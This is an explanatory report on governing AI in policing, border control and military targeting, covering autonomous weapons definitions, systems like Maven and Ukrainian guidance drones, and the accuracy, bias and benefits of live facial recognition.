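# Governing AI in security: whether unmanaged risks to rights and peace could outweigh the benefits

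## What is AI used for in security, and what does governing it involve?

AI in security is the use of artificial intelligence by police, border, intelligence and military bodies, and by the firms that supply them. Much of this use is routine. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, a survey by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists predicting when equipment will break down, routing supply convoys and training soldiers in simulators, as well as analysing satellite images and planning attacks. Disputes over governance mostly concern a smaller group of uses, in which software helps decide whom the state watches, stops, detains or kills.

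Governing these uses means putting safeguards on them. A safeguard is any rule, test, review or technical limit meant to prevent harm from an AI system. It can come from a law, a policy, a contract or the system's design.

### The chain from data to action

An agency that uses AI collects data, looks for people or objects in it, makes predictions about them, gets a recommendation and acts. One system rarely handles all of these steps, and people do much of the work between them.

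Agencies collect phone locations, among other data. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes an Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?". It reportedly tracks mobile phones and alerts its operators when a person they have already chosen as a target reaches a given place.

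The most familiar use of AI for identification is live facial recognition, in which police cameras scan faces in a public place and software immediately compares them with a list of wanted people. A system's false positive rate is the share of people not on the list (or, in war, of objects that are not targets) that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can make most alerts false when few of the people scanned are wanted. If cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of them wanted, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, police get about 100 false alerts. Even if the software also flags all ten wanted people, roughly nine in ten alerts are false.

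Blanchard and Bruun report that militaries already use predictive software to build target lists by correlation. A person can become a potential target because data on their daily habits, their "pattern of life", resembles data on people already under suspicion. This is a guess, and any mistake in the original list of suspects affects it.

AI can then recommend a course of action. One US start-up advertised a chatbot that would help choose the munition to destroy a given target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, says military software could also support decisions on whom to detain and for how long.

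Some weapons can aim and fire by themselves. One is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that takes over the aiming and firing. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons, says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Machine learning could allow autonomous weapons to be used in cluttered places full of people, as well as against missiles over open sea.

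### Why the technology is hard to fence off

The same techniques serve every kind of security body. Face-matching software works the same way whether its list holds burglary suspects, travellers whom a border force wants to turn back, foreign agents or enemy officers. In some countries, as Persi Paoli and colleagues point out, the armed forces also help the police, guard the border and fight organised crime, so a tool bought for war can end up in use at home. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC likewise warned that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread to law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

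Security AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) observe in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that private firms do much of the research and provide much of the funding. Governments buy products those firms already sell. President Trump told US security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to draw on commercial and open-source AI, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. Weapons can also contain ordinary commercial parts. Katola (2026) reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and smart cameras, in the wreckage of a Russian attack drone.

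To keep such technology out of weapons, a government would also have to keep it from many harmless buyers. Software is even harder to contain because anyone with a copy can make another. Most proposals therefore limit how people may use AI and leave the underlying technology alone. These limits are difficult to write because they must describe the uses precisely.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

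Most of the debate about AI in war concerns two kinds of system. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, such as a target, which a person then approves or rejects. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as an example.

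Blanchard and Bruun say the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, no one is harmed until a person believes it and acts on it. How well that person guards against harm depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who approves every recommendation delays a mistaken attack but doesn't prevent it.

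When a human is "in the loop", a person must start or approve each of a system's actions. When a human is "on the loop", the system acts and a person can intervene. When humans are "out of the loop", the system can act without human approval or intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US military classifies its weapons this way. Its "in the loop" category is wider than the phrase suggests, because it includes "fire and forget" missiles as long as a person picked the target or group of targets beforehand. Horowitz gives the example of a missile that flies some distance, switches on a seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. No one supervises the missile after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school.

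### One drone, several categories

The Kolibri 10 Advance, a Ukrainian attack drone, shows how easily the categories overlap. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between operator and drone in the last seconds of flight, so the drone carries a guidance module, the TFL-1, which 24 Канал's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи* described in July 2026. The operator locks on to a target from up to a kilometre away, and the drone then steers itself. While the link works, the operator can move the aim point or correct the attack. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps following the target, at up to 80 km/h, and finishes the attack alone.

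A human is in the loop when the target is locked, and more or less on the loop a few hundred metres later. After the link fails, nobody can intervene, even if the software switches its target from an army truck to the bus beside it.

Under the US definitions, this is probably not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, similarly says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that the systems now in the field keep significant human involvement, above all in the choice of target. But a module that can recognise and track a vehicle is some way towards one that can search for vehicles. The makers plan five versions of the TFL-1 with increasing autonomy, at $50–100 each, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025). If Ukraine's investigators are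 right, the Russian drone in Katola's report was already autonomous enough to choose the target it hit.

Negotiators have faced the same difficulty. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. The legal scholar Aurel Sari pointed out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that, in a network where any sensor can pass data to any weapon, the words "capable of" could make a sensor or an analysis program part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might send it data.

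In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that autonomy is a spectrum, so one should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They also want to keep decision support separate because it is not a weapon. The spectrum seems to describe the technology accurately, but it is less helpful to someone drafting a prohibition, who has to draw a line somewhere. Weapons and decision support are also harder to separate in practice in a system like the US Patriot missile battery, which has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself.

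### The layers of governance

Rules for all this come from several places at once.

- Treaties bind the states that join them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use.
- Domestic law binds a government's own agencies. The US defence act for 2026 makes the Pentagon notify Congress whenever it waives its policy on autonomous weapons.
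- Military directives are orders that a defence ministry gives itself. The waivers concern one of these, Directive 3000.09. Under it, designers must build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. That standard does not require a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) stresses.
- Procurement contracts set terms between a buyer and a seller. Firms that sell AI coding tools to the Pentagon must guarantee that they will not use government data to train models outside it, and must allow audits, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.
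- A supplier's usage policy states what the seller will not let customers do. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens.
- Technical tests check whether a system works as its makers intend. Directive 3000.09 demands trials in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and fresh trials if machine learning changes how the system operates. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that a system which passes in the desert may still fail in snow.

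These layers depend on one another, and the Anthropic case shows what happens when one fails. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon rejected the company's limits, moved to label it a "supply chain risk" and signed with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. A contract on those terms adds little where the law sets no limits, and US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI published a red line against using its technology to direct such weapons, but Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* called the company's red lines "pretty thin", partly because there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

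The layers also differ in legal force. A state or person who breaks a binding rule has broken the law. The most important binding rules here belong to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Soft law consists of declarations, principles and guidelines that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. Examples include the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, and the output of the REAIM summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in 2023, 2024 and 2026. States can agree on soft law faster, and they can drop it without breaking the law. The main route to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose 128 parties decide by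 consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The expert group that settled on the September wording works under this convention.

Directives fall in between. Soldiers must obey them, but the department that wrote Directive 3000.09 can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive its senior-level review in cases of urgent military need. A bipartisan bill in Congress from July 2026 would set firmer rules by writing human oversight of lethal AI weapons into statute, and for five years would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

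Binding rules can still fail if nobody can tell who is breaking them. Verification is important because it lets the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

### The argument in three premises

The case that unmanaged AI in security could do more harm than good comes down to three claims:

1. The benefits are real but limited.
2. The harms are large, and they fall partly on people who have no say.
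3. Competition prevents voluntary restraint.

Few critics deny the benefits outright. Even the ICRC accepts that well-designed decision support may help to reduce civilian harm. "What are the benefits, and what would make the risks outweigh them?" covers how large the benefits are and under what conditions they arise.

The claim about harm concerns both the size of the harm and its fairness. Someone who walks past a police camera has not agreed to be scanned, and a family living near a military target cannot vote in the country that chose the target. Three questions test this claim: "What does AI surveillance do to privacy and other rights?", "What has AI-assisted targeting meant for civilians in war?" and "Could AI make a crisis more likely to escalate?".

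The claim about competition rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Military planners do reason this way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". "Prevents" may be too strong, though, because a state might hold back for its own reasons, such as distrust of an unreliable weapon. "Why would military rivalry erode safeguards?" covers the mechanism, and "Has rivalry eroded safeguards in practice?" covers the record.

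Even if all three claims are true, they do not show that stronger rules would help, because that depends on whether states can write such rules and follow them. An opponent of new treaties could accept all three claims and still argue that a treaty would restrain only the states that already intended to behave well. "Which laws already bind security uses of AI, and where do they stop?" covers existing rules, while "What have international talks on military AI achieved?" and "Could rivals agree on limits to AI and check that they are kept?" cover rules that do not exist yet.

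## What are the benefits, and what would make the risks outweigh them?

Police forces, defence ministries and their suppliers publish many figures on what AI does for them, but most are counts, such as arrests per year or targets per hour. A count shows a benefit only when compared with what would have happened without the system, and that comparison is usually missing or poor.

### Arrests and missing people

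London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition more than any other British force. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and officers made 962 arrests, over a quarter of them involving violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The software raised ten false alerts. Officers spoke to six of the people flagged and arrested none. The force had not published a newer annual report by November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, but Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* gives police totals for the whole of 2025 of 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests, or about one arrest for every 3,700 faces.

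Police would have caught some of these people anyway, but clearly not all, since some had evaded ordinary policing for years. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers arrested a man who had been on the run from the courts for nearly ten years in a harassment case. In Croydon, south London, they caught a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years after missing a court date over an assault in 2004.

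The number of arrests does not show how much each one is worth. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology, works out that the woman was probably about 15 at the time of the assault. She adds that theft and similar offences accounted for the most arrests. She has also tried to find out what the arrests cost. The force says the cameras let it make more arrests with the same resources, but it does not add up the costs and has refused to tell her how many officers attend a deployment. Without those numbers, nobody outside the force can tell whether the same officers would have caught more people by knocking on doors.

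The closest thing to a comparison comes from Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts for six months from October 2025. Officers made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes of operation, and crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year before, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). The force gave no figure for a similar area without cameras, so the fall could have other causes. These figures also imply that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months. They may have deterred offenders or led to the arrest of a few prolific ones, but it would be surprising if so little use explained the whole fall.

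British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false. The deployments cost over £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time. In Croydon, scans of slightly fewer faces had led to 173 arrests. Both forces buy their software from the Japanese company NEC, so the software probably doesn't explain the difference. The railway force says it started with a limited watchlist, and that its officers made arrests during the deployments that did not come from alerts.

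*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) provides much stronger evidence than a count of arrests. It covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 that adopted facial recognition at different times, and compares the change in violence in cities that had adopted it with the change over the same years in cities that had not. It found less felony violence and fewer homicides after adoption, and no sign that the technology contributed to racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. The study can't fully separate the effects of facial recognition from those of other changes the police forces made at the time. American police have also mostly used the technology to identify a suspect from a photo after a crime, which is different from scanning a crowd.

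The research on live facial recognition is less encouraging. In *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild*, Yeung (2025) examined police trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. She concluded in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* that the trials had failed to produce clear evidence of operational benefits.

Officials also promise the technology will find missing people. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* calls facial recognition useful for this, but covers every kind, including searches of stored photos. Officers told Garbett in 2026 that London's watchlists contain no missing people, so the live cameras there cannot currently find them. In its first test of a camera van, however, Greater Manchester Police found a vulnerable man whose family or carers had reported him missing,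 according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition vans spread across seven additional UK cities*.

### Staff and time in military targeting

Armed forces collect far more data than people can look at. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the main American system for handling this data. Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. It marks possible targets and ranks the units that could strike them, and a person then selects and approves. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the wider Maven project, says analysts used to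 spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

The best-known figure on Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that about 20 people using it in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. But the 20 people were taking part in exercises that end with live fire at practice targets, which don't behave like an enemy fighting to survive. The Iraq war cell also worked about two decades earlier, so some of the gain must come from other advances in computers and satellites. Even if the true saving were only a tenth as large, 20 people would be doing the work of 200.

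CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That comparison relies on an estimate, because no one could measure how many targets the old methods would have hit on the same day.

These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often the targets were right. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes older tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and did worse outside deserts. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure. The pace keeps rising, and Probasco writes that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have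 72 seconds per decision.

### Hit rates of drones in Ukraine

The figures from Ukraine allow a clearer comparison, because pilots fly similar drones with and without AI guidance. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate at 10–20% for manually flown drones and 70–80% for drones that steer themselves. The rates differ because jamming and clumsy piloting ruin many manual attacks. At the midpoints of those ranges, 10,000 drones would score about 7,500 hits instead of 1,500. CSIS adds that precision is "not very high", since Ukrainian forces may expect a strike within a reasonable radius rather than on an exact spot.

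These numbers come from the early use of AI guidance. Only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had it when Breaking Defense (2025) reported on the plan to raise the share to half. Commanders may well have given such rare equipment to their best crews, which would make the guidance look more effective than it is.

Ukraine ran its first large official test of guidance modules in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), modules from six of the seven companies passed by hitting at least twice in three tries. That shows the technology works, but with so few tries, a module that hits half the time would pass half the time. The official figures also show ten times as many hits with AI guidance as at the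 start of the year, which mostly reflects how fast its use is spreading. The makers of the Kolibri's guidance module claim that it makes missions two to four times as effective, but 24 Канал noted that they gave few details about their tests.

### Mine clearance and cyber defence

Critics object least to uses of AI that are meant to prevent harm, such as mine clearance. A drone with image-recognition software can search a field for mines before anyone walks on it. A false alarm leads to some careful digging, but a missed mine can kill, so the software should be judged by the share of mines it misses, compared with the share that a team with metal detectors misses on the same ground.

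In cyber defence, AI can search code for flaws and networks for signs of an intruder. The benefit is the attacks it prevents, which are hard to estimate from the number of flaws found, even though that number is easy to publish. Attackers can run the same search, and finding a flaw helps the defender only if the repair reaches users before somebody exploits it. Time to repair is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the number of flaws found.

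### Could better information spare civilians?

The most important benefit that supporters claim for military AI is fewer civilian deaths. This is plausible because an officer with more complete information can notice that a building on the target list is now a school, wait for a street to empty, or choose a smaller bomb. Maven's screens outline no-strike zones in blue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), and CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

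The evidence that AI-assisted targeting spares civilians is thin. None of the figures on Maven or on Ukraine's drones measures harm to civilians. A proper test would compare civilian deaths per strike, with and without the software, for similar targets in similar places. Even if the software reduced deaths per strike, total deaths could rise, because an army can use the added efficiency to strike more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that an army hits 100 targets a day and 10% of them are mistakes. If AI halves the error rate and lets the army hit 1,000 targets a day, mistakes rise from 10 a day to 50. Civilians as a whole are then in more danger, unless the faster campaign also ends the war sooner. "What has AI-assisted targeting meant for civilians in war?" covers the record.

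### What "outweigh" requires

Deciding whether the risks outweigh the benefits requires comparing a steady, visible gain with a loss that will probably not happen this year. The usual method is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI in security brings a country a benefit worth 100 a year. Each year there is also a 5% chance of a disaster that does 3,000 worth of harm, perhaps a war that starts with a false alarm, or a government that uses its cameras to track the opposition. The expected loss is 5% of 3,000, or 150, so the net value is minus 50. The risks outweigh the benefit when the yearly chance of disaster is above 100 divided by 3,000, about 3.3%. If governance reduces the benefit by a fifth and cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%, the benefit falls to 80, the expected loss falls to 30 and the net value rises to plus 50.

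The result depends heavily on the 5% figure. The table changes only that figure, so governance still costs 20 and removes four-fifths of the risk throughout.

| Yearly chance of disaster without governance | Net value without governance | Net value with governance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −50 | +50 |
| 3.3% | 0 | +60 |
| 1% | +70 | +74 |
| 0.5% | +85 | +77 |

Above 3.3%, the country would be better off without the technology than with it ungoverned. Below about 0.8%, governance isn't worthwhile. In between, the benefits outweigh the risks even without governance, but governance is still worthwhile. So a person can consistently deny that unmanaged AI does more harm than good and still want strong rules for it, though people often confuse the two questions.

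Nobody knows the yearly chance of a disaster well, and waiting is a slow way to learn it. If the true chance were 5% a year, a country would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. At 1%, it would have a 90% chance. A decade without a disaster is therefore weak evidence about whether the yearly chance is 1% or 5%. Ruling out the break-even chance with 95% confidence would take nearly 90 years without a disaster, and the technology will change within five. The size of the loss is also a guess. If the loss is 30,000, the break-even chance drops to 0.33%, and if it is 1,000, the break-even chance rises to 10%.

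People have to use near misses, tests and arguments about how things could go wrong to estimate the probability of harm, and sensible people reach very different estimates. Someone who is confident about whether the risks outweigh the benefits is usually confident about this one probability, and it is fair to ask why.

### Objections to the sum

The calculation measures arrests, privacy and lives on a single scale, and many critics think that is a mistake. In LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*, Chris Jones of the charity Statewatch says he is entirely opposed to facial recognition and that a society claiming to be free and democratic shouldn't have it in its streets. On a view like this, even doubling the number of arrests wouldn't strengthen the police's case. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security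 and liberty* (2026) reports campaigners' complaint that the police screen large numbers of people without suspecting any of them individually.

Garbett's version concedes more and is perhaps harder to answer. She points out that the state could end crime by putting everyone in prison. Nobody wants that, so everybody already thinks that some gains in safety aren't worth the liberty lost. She thinks this is true of live facial recognition, and accepts that other people draw the line elsewhere. This is still a kind of weighing, in which liberty counts heavily.

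Supporters reply that victims have rights too. London's cameras flagged a convicted stalker and registered sex offender whom a court had forbidden to hide his browsing history. Officers checked his phone or computer and found that he was hiding that history, and he went to prison. A woman whose stalker lives nearby might reasonably ask why strangers' objections to a brief scan should count for more than her safety.

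Human rights law forbids some acts, such as torture, whatever their benefits, but it lets a state limit privacy if the limit is necessary and proportionate. A High Court judge ruled in April 2026 that the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition was lawful. Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, said after the railway trial that the police have to show that each deployment is proportionate and necessary. The missing comparisons are therefore a legal problem as well as a statistical one, because it is hard to show that scanning half a million people was necessary without showing what less intrusive methods would have achieved.

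A net total also doesn't show who gains and who is harmed. Garbett reports that in 2025, London officers stopped 925 people after alerts and took no further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Some of those stops were probably useful checks on people under court orders, but others delayed and embarrassed people for no benefit. The Metropolitan Police sent its cameras 145 times that year to areas with a lower share of white residents than the London average, and 86 times to other areas. The force says it goes where crime is high. If so, the people it scans most would also gain most from less crime, and 61% of the offences behind the Croydon arrests did take place in Croydon. But a shop worker's gain from fewer robberies doesn't help a teenager on the same street whom the police keep stopping.

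Benefits and harms are split much more sharply in war, where one country gets faster targeting and people in another are harmed by the mistakes. If the attacker gets the benefit of 100 and foreigners bear the loss of 3,000, an attacker that counts only its own gains and losses will see a net benefit every year.

The last objection is that the example scores a country without AI at zero, although a country that gives up a useful weapon may be easier to attack. Suppose that going without AI adds a 2% yearly chance of a defeat that counts as a loss of 3,000. The expected loss is 60 a year, which is worse than the minus 50 of using AI with no governance at all. This is a good objection, and for a country like Ukraine the danger isn't hypothetical. In this example, however, governed AI still comes out best at plus 50. The objection is therefore a reason not to abstain from AI. It counts against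 safeguards only if safeguards make a country lose, which is the subject of "Why would military rivalry erode safeguards?".

### The case that delay is the greater danger

Many of the people who run these programmes think that the most likely disaster is falling behind, because an enemy may find targets first if they spend a year being cautious. The Pentagon has reasoned this way since 2017, when the founding memo of the Maven project called for AI to keep the US military's advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme. "It is imperative that we invest now and with focus", he wrote in a letter quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). He wanted decisions made with AI to become the cornerstone of US strategy.

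The firms make a similar case. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Congress in 2024 that Maven already had tens of thousands of users and urged it to provide more money. Palantir also rejects the premise that greater speed reduces the human role. It says its software doesn't make lethal decisions and people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Ukraine's drone makers offer the most concrete argument, which is that every month without guidance modules means more attacks lost to jamming, and soldiers must put themselves at risk to make up for them. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology body, wants to spread automatic guidance as widely as possible and let soldiers decide when to use it.

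Rowley, London's police commissioner, makes the same argument about criminals, warning in AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to keep pace with them. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. In their view, delaying the technology leaves dangerous people free who would otherwise be in custody.

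The case against waiting for safeguards is strongest in Ukraine, where the gain from AI is large and the harm of going without it is visible every day. It is weaker in London, where the police haven't shown how much the cameras add to ordinary work. It also depends on safeguards being slow, and some take very little time. Ukraine's September test was a safeguard, and it held back only one of seven companies' modules, while the other six were recommended for purchase. The 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven in 90-day cycles, which gave soldiers a better system sooner because when they noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate, they could get the developers to improve it quickly.

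The bill now before Congress would require an officer to confirm each target at the moment of attack against a source that does not use AI. A unit that could have approved 1,000 targets in an hour would then approve fewer. Whether that is a loss depends on how many of the 1,000 would have been mistakes, and the published figures on Maven's speed do not include that number.

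## What does AI surveillance do to privacy and other rights?

Following a suspect used to take a team of people. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that covertly tailing someone by car cost $275 an hour because it took five agents. A GPS tracker left on the car for four weeks cost about 36 cents an hour. The high cost of tailing people protected privacy in practice, regardless of the law, because police had to choose whom to follow and needed a good enough reason to justify the expense.

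Someone still had to review what trackers and cameras recorded, and AI removes much of that work too. British police run around 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. An officer looking at one photo per second without stopping would need 220 days to finish a single search. There is some evidence that the software replaces staff. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

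AI also makes it easier to join separate records. A tax file contains an address, a phone company stores a customer's movements, and a road camera photographs number plates. Each record is fairly harmless alone, but software that matches names, faces and numbers across them can build a profile that no single agency set out to collect. Removing names offers little protection. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of them.

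US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has tools for both recognizing faces and joining data. Its agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph a person's face and search government records for a match. People cannot decline the scan, and the government keeps the photo for 15 years even if they are citizens, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App, DHS Document Says* (2025). ICE hired Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system, to join data. Wired's *ICE Is Paying Palantir $30 Million to Build 'ImmigrationOS' Surveillance Platform* (2025) describes software meant to help choose whom to deport and track who has left the country.

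### Why most alerts can be wrong

Wanted people are rare in any crowd, so most alerts can be false even when the software seldom errs. Suppose 20 of 100,000 people scanned are wanted, and the software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Police get 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts are correct.

The 0.1% comes from Britain's College of Policing, which suggests that live systems should wrongly flag fewer than one person in 1,000 in most operations. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, cites this guidance in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) and found that the product did much better. The test used video from 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past police cameras among the ordinary crowd. At a setting that some police deployments have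 used, the software detected 89% of the people on its watchlist. It wrongly flagged one person in 5,700 with 18,000 photos on the list, and one in 57,000 with 1,800 photos. The table applies those rates to the same crowd of 100,000.

| False positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (limit in police guidance) | 18 | 100 | 15% |
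| 1 in 5,700 (Corsight, 18,000 photos) | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 1 in 57,000 (Corsight, 1,800 photos) | 18 | 2 | 91% |

The software compares each face with every photo on the list, so a list a tenth as long gives it a tenth as many chances to make a false match. But the last row assumes that all 20 wanted people are still on the shorter list. If police cut the list at random, only about two of the 20 would remain, and the share of correct alerts would fall back to about 50%, though police would stop far fewer innocent people than with the full list. To make the alerts more reliable, police have to keep the people likely to walk past that camera and drop the rest.

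London's police report better results than any in the table. They had ten false alerts in more than three million faces, or roughly one in 300,000, so most of their alerts were correct. In the British Transport Police trial, by contrast, the only alert was false. If nobody on the watchlist walks past, any alert will be false, however accurate the software.

### Whom the software gets wrong

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. *FRTE Demographics* describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of face recognition algorithms on pairs of photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and counts how often each algorithm wrongly matches them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that among the ten best systems, this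 false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. For the top performer in March 2025, the rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

One likely cause is the training data. An algorithm that has learned from few faces of one group gets less practice at telling members of that group apart. Better cameras won't fix this, because such errors occur even with photos of pristine quality. (Poor photos mostly cause the opposite error, in which the software misses a true match.)

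The exact ratios may be unreliable, because narrow groups have few photos, which makes their rates noisy, and a wrongly labelled photo can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation's researchers that the gap between racial groups in practice is about 1.5 times. That is far below 23 times, but outsiders can't check it.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, reports tests of the facial recognition software used with Britain's Police National Database. The software, made by Cognitec, scores how similar two faces are and returns only photos that score above a threshold. Testers searched for volunteers whose photos were not in the database, so any result was a mistake. The first four columns of figures show how often these mistakes occurred, and the last shows how often the software found people who were in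 the database.

| Threshold | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women | True matches found, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 99.5% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is imprecise because the white figure has a standard error as large as itself, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The Home Office says the setting police used finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The test database was about 100 times smaller than the real one, so at the same threshold, real searches probably return wrong people more often than the table shows.

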